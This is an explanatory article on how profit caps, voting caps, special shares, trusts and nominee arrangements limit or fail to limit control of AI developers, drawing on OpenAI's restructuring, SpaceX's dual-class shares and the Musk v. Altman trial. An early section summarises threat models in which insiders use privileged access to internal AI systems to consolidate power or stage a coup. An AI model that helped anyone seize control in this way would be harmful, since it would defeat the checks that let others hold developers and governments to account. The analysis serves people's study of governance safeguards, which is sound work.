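# Limits on concentrated control of AI developers: profit caps, trusts, voting caps and the nominees that evade them

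## What control of a company consists of and the devices that limit it

Several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have legal structures meant to stop one investor, founder or business partner from taking control of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, capped its investors' profits from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has given a trust the power to elect a majority of its directors. Long before these companies existed, trading companies, banks, co-operatives and a news agency restricted how much one holder could own or vote. Some of those limits worked, but shareholders evaded others by spreading their holdings across other people's names, as they did at the East India Company and the Second Bank of the United States.

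### Shares, votes and directors

A share usually carries an economic right and a separate right to vote. The economic right is to part of any dividend, and part of whatever is left over if the owners sell the company or wind it up. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. They also vote on mergers and on amendments to the charter, the document that sets out the rights attached to each kind of share. Control means the power to choose a company's directors or decide its major actions, whoever owns the economic stake. Capture means control by a person or group whom the organisation's rules should have kept out.

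Control of a company is not proportional to votes. If shareholders fill each board seat by a separate majority vote, a holder with 51% of the votes fills every seat, even if another holder has the other 49%. In practice, a much smaller share can be enough because small shareholders often do not vote. If a charter amendment needs a two-thirds majority, anyone with slightly more than a third of the votes can block it, so a holder with too few votes to elect a board may still be able to keep rules that favor it.

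When every share carries one vote, shareholders have voting power in proportion to their economic stake. The European Commission's *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union*, an outside study published in 2007, examined how listed companies depart from this rule. A legal survey in the archive of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) gives the Commission's definition of the principle as a proportionate allocation between ownership and control, where "ownership" means rights to the company's cash flow. The most common departure in American technology companies is a second class of stock with extra votes. If one class carries ten votes a share and the other carries one, a person who holds all the ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes once those shares exceed one-eleventh of all shares, about 9.1 per cent.

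It used to be unusual for a company to have more than one class of stock. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41 per cent did, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

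OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Being a PBC does not change who elects a company's directors.

### Why control of an AI developer matters

In most companies, a bad controller mainly harms the other shareholders. The worry that a bad controller of an AI developer could harm everybody else depends on a forecast of what the developer's products will be able to do.

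Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, give one of the fullest recent versions of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. They estimate that once such systems match human experts at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ. States, companies and branches of government can check each other only while no party can vastly outthink and outperform the rest, and such a developer might be able to. People with privileged or secret access to its systems could use them to try to persuade key decision-makers.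 In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's co-operation, which would make power easier to seize and keep.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI systems that developers use internally before anyone outside sees them, describes a scenario in which one executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to consolidate power. A coup that relied on AI systems would need few conspirators, whereas a traditional coup needs many, any of whom can refuse or talk. According to Anthropic's own measurements, cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If these figures are roughly right, an executive there depends less than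 before on staff who might refuse.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". He cited their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

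None of this has happened, and the argument depends on several conditions being met. Chan and colleagues concede that AI systems may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before they are superhuman in general, which would give everyone else time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains may slow even very capable systems. Rivals may catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power.

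The case for limiting control of a developer holds even without the extreme outcome, because a few companies make decisions with large effects on outsiders (when to release a system, who gets the unrestricted version, whether to stop a training run) and a person whom nobody can dismiss in practice might make them badly. The board has the legal authority to dismiss that person, so it matters who elects the board. Share structures are only a partial safeguard, because a board can act on a misuse of secret access only if it learns of it.

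The people who might capture a developer are a varied group, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about another:

- An investor can buy enough shares to elect the board.
- A founder can keep high-vote shares from the early days and never give them up.
- Managers can end up in charge without owning much at all, where shareholders are too scattered to organise and the board in effect picks its own successors.
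- Employees can hold stock as a bloc, or threaten to leave together.
- A commercial partner may supply the computing power or the customers that the company cannot do without.
- A state can take a stake, buy on terms it dictates, or legislate.

### Five devices

A voting cap is a rule that one holder may cast no more than a set number or share of votes, however many shares it owns. An exhibit to the European study, also in the ECGI archive, gives the example of a company in which no shareholder may cast votes on more than 3 per cent of the registered capital. It also classes "one head, one vote", which gives each member a single vote regardless of holding, as a voting cap. A capped holder still collects its dividends, and it can still sell in a way that hurts the share price or refuse to put up more capital unless the board does as it asks.

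A holding cap goes further by limiting the amount or share of the equity that one holder may own. It restrains the holder's economic stake as well as their vote. It does not restrain a group of holders who each stay under the cap and vote together, or a lender or supplier who owns no shares. It also prevents any single backer from providing much of the equity, which is a significant drawback for AI developers because they need very large sums.

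A return cap limits the total money an investor can receive and sends the excess to another body, such as a nonprofit. A company with such a cap is often called "capped-profit". Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of five times the investment, and the stake would otherwise have paid out $80 million. The investor receives $50 million and the nonprofit receives $30 million. If the stake had paid out $40 million, the cap would have changed nothing, so for most of a company's life the investor has the usual incentives. The cap does not limit votes, board seats or contracts, so it hardly affects an investor who wants control for reasons other than dividends.

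A special share has little or no economic value but carries a defined power, such as electing directors or vetoing changes to the charter. Governments have used one version, the golden share, to keep some control over companies they have privatised. In the AI cases, a trust or foundation holds the power instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects directors through a single share. The holder has only the powers defined in the charter, does not run the company, and may know only what managers tell it. Somebody also has to choose the trustees, which raises the same question of control over the trust itself.

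Non-voting stock gives investors the economic rights of a share without the vote, except where the law requires one. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google hold such stock in Anthropic. They still have their bargaining power as financiers and suppliers. Non-voting stock also gives each voting share a larger fraction of the vote. If 60 of a company's 100 shares carry no vote, 21 of the other 40 make a majority, and whoever owns those 21 controls the company with about a fifth of the equity.

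### How a cap works, and how five names defeat it

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, each share carries one vote and no holder may cast more than 10. One investor owns 45 shares, and many small holders, all well below the cap, own the other 55. The cap cuts the investor's votes from 45 to 10 and the total from 100 to 65, so the investor's share of the vote falls from 45 per cent to 15.4 per cent.

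Now the investor transfers the shares into the names of five friends, nine each, on the understanding that they will vote as told. Each friend is under the cap, but together they cast 45 votes in 100.

| Arrangement | Investor's votes | Total votes | Investor's share | Investor has a majority of votes cast if turnout among the other shares is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 45 | 100 | 45% | 81.8% |
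| Cap of 10, all shares in one name | 10 | 65 | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| Cap of 10, nine shares in each of five names | 45 | 100 | 45% | 81.8% |

The last column shows the practical effect. An investor with 45 votes wins any contested election in which the holders of fewer than 45 of the other 55 shares vote, which is likely when those shares are scattered among small holders. With 10 votes, the investor wins only if almost none of the other holders vote.

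The number of names needed is the number of shares divided by the cap, rounded up, which here is five. Under a rule of one vote per person it would be 45, and all 45 people would have to obey and keep quiet. A strict cap is therefore harder to evade than a loose one, but it also takes more votes away from honest large holders.

The five friends are nominees. A nominee is a person or company registered as the holder of shares that belong, wholly or partly, to someone else, called the beneficial owner. A beneficial owner receives a share's profits or directs its vote, whether or not they are on the register. Most nominee holdings are innocent. Brokers hold shares for clients, trustees hold them for families, and a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that exists to hold one investment for several investors, replaces what might be fifty names on the register with one.

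SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that shares attributed to one person can be spread across many names on the register without any concealment. SpaceX is the rocket and satellite company that acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and the document is the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, as amended on 3 June. It lists 503 million Class A shares, 6.7 per cent of the class after the offering, under one director, the investor Antonio Gracias. Thirty separate funds and companies hold these shares, and the largest has about 1.3 per cent. The prospectus counts them all under his name because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, generally treats anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell shares as their beneficial owner. Gracias disclaims ownership beyond his own financial interest.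 SpaceX has no voting cap, but a 2 per cent cap applied separately to each registered holder would not limit any of the thirty.

A proxy authorizes one person to cast another's vote. Shareholders who cannot attend a meeting routinely give proxies. A proxy can also transfer control without a transfer of shares, so careful drafters treat granting one like transferring shares. Under SpaceX's charter, a ten-vote share generally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it or makes a binding agreement to hand over its vote, "by proxy or otherwise".

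Rules against acting in concert also counter this trick. They treat holders who co-ordinate, by agreement or conduct, as a single holder. In the example, such a rule would add the five friends' shares together and apply the cap once, putting the investor back at 10 votes in 65. Co-ordination is hard to prove, because five people who always vote the same way may simply hold the same views.

Nominees are usually tied to the person behind them by a side arrangement, a contract outside the company's charter that moves money, votes or influence between parties. The investor might lend each friend the price of nine shares and take an option to buy the shares back at that price. The friends then bear no risk and can make no gain, so they have good reason to vote as the lender wants. Loans, options, voting agreements and supply contracts are lawful and common, and one can decide an election even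 if the company is not a party to it or does not know about it.

### A developer without a cap

SpaceX is a developer whose founder has accepted no limit of this kind. Its Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX calculated that Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, would hold 82.4 per cent of the votes after the offering, or 82.3 per cent if the underwriting banks took up their option on extra shares. The correct figure is 82.3 per cent, because the banks took up the option in full, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated 15 June. A table in the prospectus gives 84.4 per cent because it counts 350 million shares that he had options to acquire. His economic stake is about 46 per cent, based on the share counts in the prospectus, including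 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote but that vest only if he meets performance and other conditions.

Class B holders can control the board even without a majority of all votes because, voting separately, they elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this in a letter of 9 June as a second departure from equal voting, independent of the ten votes per Class B share (CII 2026). The objection has some force, because Musk would still choose that majority of the board as long as he held more Class B shares than all the other Class B holders combined. On the June share counts, that would take less than 4 per cent of the company.

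Removing Elon Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director also needs a majority of the Class B votes, and he has more than nine-tenths of them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that pension funds had complained that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. Shareholders can do little in court, because a provision under Texas law bars suits by those who together hold less than 3 per cent of the stock and an arbitration clause rules out class actions, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. In 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control of that company to steer it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

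### The objection from entrenchment, and four questions

SpaceX has no voting cap, and its chief executive cannot be removed. A cap can produce the same result. Suppose the managers of the 100-share company are incompetent or worse, and a buyer acquires 60 shares in order to replace them. Under the cap the buyer casts only 10 of 50 votes, and the managers keep their jobs unless the scattered small shareholders organise against them. Special shares and non-voting stock have the same weakness, because each takes power from someone who might have used it to remove a bad insider and gives it to someone else.

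It is unclear how much harm unequal voting does in ordinary companies. According to European Sources Online's *McCreevy steps back from big push for 'one-share, one-vote'* (2007), the 2007 study found no conclusive evidence that unequal voting worsens performance or governance, but some evidence that investors dislike it. Ritter's figures, again from Lichtenberg, favour unequal votes. Technology companies that listed with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so the gap may reflect which companies adopt such structures more than the effects of the structures themselves. These findings concern how shareholders fared, so they are little evidence of whether a developer's controller would act well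 towards people who own no shares.

Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that it is hubris to make one person's judgement the last line of defence. Whitehead accepts that orthodox governance also has a poor record, since most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had met its criteria on paper, but the argument still seems right. The risk that a limit will entrench insiders is a reason to ask who could remove them once the limit has weakened outsiders, but it doesn't justify having no limits.

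Four questions help to distinguish limits that work from those that only appear to: whom the limit binds, who can change it, how it can be evaded, and who would notice. A rule aimed at investors may leave a founder or a supplier free. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may simply remove safeguards set up by others once these become inconvenient, and a cap that a friendly board and an ordinary majority can repeal will last only as long as they want it to. Using nominees is the oldest way to evade a limit, but a loan or a supply contract may work as well. If one person pays for 45 shares and divides them equally among five nominees, the share register shows only five names with nine shares each. To discover the arrangement, someone needs the authority to ask where the money came from and a reason to use that authority.

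## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, so it had no shares to sell. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that March it announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. The nonprofit controlled the company, and investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns. The cap lasted until October 2025. The nonprofit still has formal control, but when its board used that control to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, it agreed within five days to reinstate him.

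### The partnership and its first cap

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Their stakes gave them no vote in electing the nonprofit's board, whose members chose their own successors.

OpenAI (2019) described several rules meant to keep the limited partners' financial interests from influencing the board. Every limited partner signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time. Those who did could not vote on matters where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts.

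OpenAI negotiated the return cap separately with each limited partner. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. It expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

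TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment, on which returns would stop at $1 billion. The order of payment determines where any further money goes. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a summary by a research vendor, the earliest investors and employees were paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit took the surplus. The summary is weak evidence for the exact order, but expert testimony in 2026 also put the nonprofit's claim to the surplus last.

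As a simplified example, suppose that first-round investors and employees have capped claims of $20 billion in total, later investors have another $80 billion, and each group is paid in full before the next receives anything. The $10 million investor holds a twentieth of the first group's claims, so it has received $500 million once the company has paid out $10 billion. At $20 billion, it has its full $1 billion and receives nothing more. The next $80 billion goes to the later investors, and the nonprofit receives everything after that. If the company pays out $500 billion over its life, the nonprofit gets $400 billion and the investor gets $1 billion.

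A capped investor was therefore a little like a lender, with a fixed maximum claim, while the nonprofit had the open-ended claim that shareholders usually have. But the first-round cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments ever made. TechCrunch reported at the launch that some people already feared OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups.

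### Later caps and the yearly increase

For several years, outsiders knew of the later caps only from remarks and press reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The post's author took him to mean the multiple for new investors. The post also cited 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. The author preferred to call OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors, which seems the more accurate label.

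A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board emerged in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the memo gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on that $13 billion. That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark. GeekWire, which followed the testimony by audio, reports that a footnote in the memo described a 20 per cent annual increase starting in 2025. The press reports of 2023 were therefore right, at least about Microsoft.

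Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years, which is true only if they compound. With compounding, the target reaches $191 billion after four years and about $570 billion after ten, if Microsoft has received nothing by then. Some increase is defensible, because seven times an investor's money is a far worse return after twenty years than after five. But if the company grows by less than 20 per cent a year, the unpaid target grows faster than the company does, and the nonprofit gets further from receiving a surplus.

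David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to meet every target under the 2023 agreement. That sum included a $6.08 billion target for the nonprofit on intellectual property valued at $60.8 million, the same multiple of 100 that first-round investors received. By his figures, the nonprofit's target was 2.2 per cent of the total and Microsoft's was a third. Schizer said the yearly increases would also reduce the surplus due to the nonprofit afterwards. OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony, according to Local News Matters.

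### What the cap could and could not do

OpenAI's one purpose for the cap was to ensure that most of the value the company created would benefit everyone. The cap would do little for the public if OpenAI became just a large software company. But if OpenAI came to earn a substantial part of the world's income, investors' capped returns would be a small share of the total, and the nonprofit would receive nearly all of the money.

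A cap also weakens one motive for seizing a company. An investor who expects to reach the cap anyway gains no extra return by forcing the board to sacrifice safety for profit. This applies only when the investor's expected return is near or above the cap.

The profit caps also gave investors a motive to abolish them. While people expected OpenAI to stay small, the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was worth little, and investors had no reason to contest it. As expectations rose, more of the company's expected value lay above the caps and investors stood to gain more from abolishing them, so the pressure to do so was likely to be strongest just when the caps began to matter.

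The cap also did not make OpenAI less dependent on capital. Investors had no vote in the partnership, but they could refuse or attach conditions whenever OpenAI asked them for more money. Microsoft supplied much of the computing power as well as the money. OpenAI also depended on its staff, and no rule could make them stay.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Directors accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" and cited concerns about safety procedures. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed him, later testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. The board did not need anyone's permission to dismiss him. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

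Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company by the next day. He offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and any other employee who left. Employees threatened to leave together, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and the directors who had removed him, except Adam D'Angelo, gave up their seats.

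Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threat of a walkout much more credible and so gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board keep its employees, whom he expected recruiters to hire away, and that he never got a clear answer about why it had acted. Whatever his motive, the offer made it much less risky for staff to threaten to leave. The directors still had the legal right to insist on their decision, but the company might have lost almost all its staff if they had.

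Microsoft also had a say in who replaced them. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had approved some candidates and objected to others. According to GeekWire, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's current chairman, testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments.

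On this evidence, Microsoft influenced the choice of OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be independent of investors, but did not control the company. It had this influence without holding any votes. The return cap was largely irrelevant because Microsoft was protecting its access to OpenAI's technology and people as well as its share of future profits. The 2019 rules were designed to deal with directors' conflicts of interest and did not help against a walkout.

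Formal control worked better against a bidder that OpenAI did not depend on. In February 2025 Musk made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, and the board refused. A bidder for an ordinary company can often take the offer directly to its shareholders, but the nonprofit had no shareholders.

### How the cap was removed

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investment would become debt if OpenAI did not convert into a for-profit company free of the nonprofit's control within two years. The investors had no vote on whether to convert, but such a term makes refusal expensive, because a lender can demand repayment on a fixed date and is paid before anyone owed a share of the profits. OpenAI was also spending more than it earned.

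In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and concentrate on charitable work. Former employees, rival companies and charity-law specialists objected that the nonprofit would give up the control that the structure was meant to protect. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still intended to replace the capped claims with ordinary stock.

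Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when it seemed that a single AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies. Competition may prevent any one developer from collecting an extreme windfall, but then the cap would cost investors almost nothing, and they would have had little reason to insist on its removal. They may have insisted partly because investors dislike unfamiliar contracts and a stock market listing is much easier with ordinary shares. Even so, investors who pay to remove a cap presumably think it might one day limit their returns.

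OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when the for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, still controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the stock. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI. OpenAI said Microsoft's stake was 32.5 per cent before the effect of recent funding rounds. The change also met the last condition for the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest a total of $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

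The cap was a set of contracts between OpenAI and its investors, so the two sides could agree to drop it. The public stood to gain from the surplus but was not a party to those contracts. The attorneys general could object on its behalf, and they obtained conditions on how the Foundation would exercise control.

### The nonprofit's payoff before and after

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends mainly on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let D be the total it ever distributes and C the capped claims of everyone except the nonprofit. Under the cap, the nonprofit receives D − C, or nothing if D is smaller than C. With 26 per cent of the stock, it receives 0.26D. The two are equal when 0.74D = C, or D = 1.35C.

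The table below is hypothetical but starts from figures in Schizer's testimony. Excluding the nonprofit's own $6 billion, the claims in 2023 came to about $269 billion. If they all rose by 20 per cent a year for four years, with nothing paid in the meantime, they would reach $558 billion. The table leaves out anything the nonprofit might collect on its own small claim before the other claimants are paid in full.

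| Total paid out ($bn) | Nonprofit under the cap, claims of $269bn | Nonprofit under the cap, claims of $558bn | Nonprofit with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 363 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| 500 | 231 | 0 | 130 |
| 754 | 485 | 196 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 442 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 4,442 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit does better with the stock if OpenAI pays out less than $363 billion, or less than $754 billion after four years of increases. Above those totals, the old arrangement is better, and the gap widens by 74 cents for every additional dollar paid out. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of paying out $300 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion, then on the lower set of claims the nonprofit would do better with the stock nine times out of ten, but its average payoff would be about $200 billion, compared with about $500 billion under the cap. The difference comes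 from the unlikely $5 trillion case, and extreme cases like that were the reason for having a cap.

The real exchange was more complicated. New share issues dilute the 26 per cent, but under the old structure new investors would have added capped claims of their own, so new investment would have reduced what the nonprofit stood to receive either way. Schizer's total also omits the money raised in 2024 and 2025, and including it would raise the break-even point. The Foundation received rights to additional shares too. At the end of 2025 its stock was worth about $140.2 billion and those rights another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Finally, a shareholder can sell shares or collect dividends long before the last capped investor would have received its full amount.

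The exchange was reasonable, and possibly generous, for a nonprofit that wanted dependable money for charitable work. But it greatly weakened the protection against one company collecting an enormous share of the world's wealth. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received almost everything above a fixed sum. Under the new ones, it would receive about a quarter of such a windfall, before dilution.

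### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control. He sued in 2024, when he already owned a rival developer, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the laboratory into a business that enriched them, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, although other outlets put the figure at $150 billion.

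Schizer made the best argument against the restructuring that the jury heard. He said a charity may work with investors, but the value it creates must not make other people rich while leaving the charity short of funds. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that his own stake was worth almost $30 billion. Another of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that the Foundation, however rich, was not itself developing safe AGI, which was why Musk had given his money. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and of no grants it had made. EconoTimes reports about $41 million in grants during 2025, so he was evidently unaware of some.

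OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that there was no evidence that Musk's donations were restricted or that anyone had promised to keep the business a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Taylor said that ordinary stock attracted a wider range of investors, which made the mission more likely to succeed. Nadella stressed the risk Microsoft had taken when nobody else would fund the laboratory. When Molo asked him about the $92 billion target, he replied that the return could as easily have been zero. That risk is a good argument for a high cap on Microsoft's early investment, but a weaker one for removing the cap in 2025, when much of the risk had passed.

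On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide between these arguments. He had three years to bring the claim of breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each claim was in time only if he had no reason to sue before a cutoff date, which varied by claim between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said that he understood what had happened only in 2023. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. Questioned by a Microsoft lawyer, Nadella confirmed that Musk never contacted him to object to the investments of 2019 and 2023 or to an exclusive licence in 2020.

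The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. According to Fortune, she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot". Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the merits of any claim they found was filed too late. The outcome therefore does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, and other charities cannot safely treat it as approval of a similar conversion.

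Musk announced that he would appeal. Part of his case is still open, so he first needed a final judgment on the whole case or the judge's permission to appeal the decided part separately. He asked for that permission on 19 May. By mid-August, according to Mondaq, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is a separate case about trade secrets. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that in July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk's remaining claims mostly concern competition between AI companies, and the judge has expressed doubts about them. Unless an appeal court revives the charitable-trust claim, this case will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders were free to commercialise the charity as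 they did.

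## The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors since October 2025

Since 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI through special Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit no longer manages the company itself, as it could in the old partnership, but it must approve certain major changes and has a committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing an AI model. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people who supervise the company also help run it.

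### What the Class N stock does

The Foundation's powers appear in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed to know that neither California, where it has its headquarters, nor Delaware, under whose law it operates, would object to the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same conditions after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

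The table sets out the main clauses of the California memorandum.

| Decision | The Foundation's power | 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a PBC director | Sole power | No |
| Remove a PBC director | Has the power, but not exclusively | No |
| Change the PBC's mission | Must approve in writing | Yes |
| Sell or merge the company | Must approve in writing | Yes, if control changes |
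| Sell material assets | Must approve in writing | Only if control changes |
| Create other stock that votes on electing directors | Must approve in writing, with an exception for some Class B stock | Only if it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Issue more Class N stock | Must approve in writing | Only if it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Amend the governance guidelines | Must approve in writing | No |
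| Give up the Class N stock | Decides alone | Not listed by name |

The Foundation's approval rights block the obvious ways around its power to appoint directors. Without its consent, the PBC cannot create another class of stock that elects most of the board, or merge into a new company whose charter omits the Class N rights. The PBC does not need consent for ordinary business, such as budgets, supply contracts and the choice of chief executive. On those matters, the Foundation must rely on the directors it has chosen or replace them.

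The approvals also apply only to particular legal documents. The mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is the one that binds directors, and the memorandum left it unchanged. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, as a scholar of nonprofits noted in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, treats this change as the removal of safety from the mission itself.

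The attorney general's 21 days begin only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a change he opposed. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without his written consent, which makes it harder to undo than the old profit caps, which OpenAI and its investors could drop between themselves.

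### Who else can remove a director

In the memorandum, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* went further than the memorandum, reporting that the Foundation had the sole power to do both.

Other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of lawyers and campaigners, cites a provision of the PBC's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Holders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation then appoints the replacements, so investors cannot install a board of their own. But they can still remove a director who they think puts the mission too far ahead of the share price, and that may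 influence the other directors.

Investors would have found this power hard to use when the restructuring took effect. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors about 47 per cent. If each share carries one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, removing a director against the Foundation's opposition would have required about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. That was impossible without Microsoft, and even with Microsoft it required more than four-fifths of the shares held by employees and other investors.

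### Control without the 26 per cent stake

The Foundation holds its Class N stock separately from its ordinary shares, so it could sell its whole economic stake and still appoint every director. Bracy and Orson Aguilar make this point in their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Anthropic's Class T share likewise separates the choice of directors from ownership of the company.

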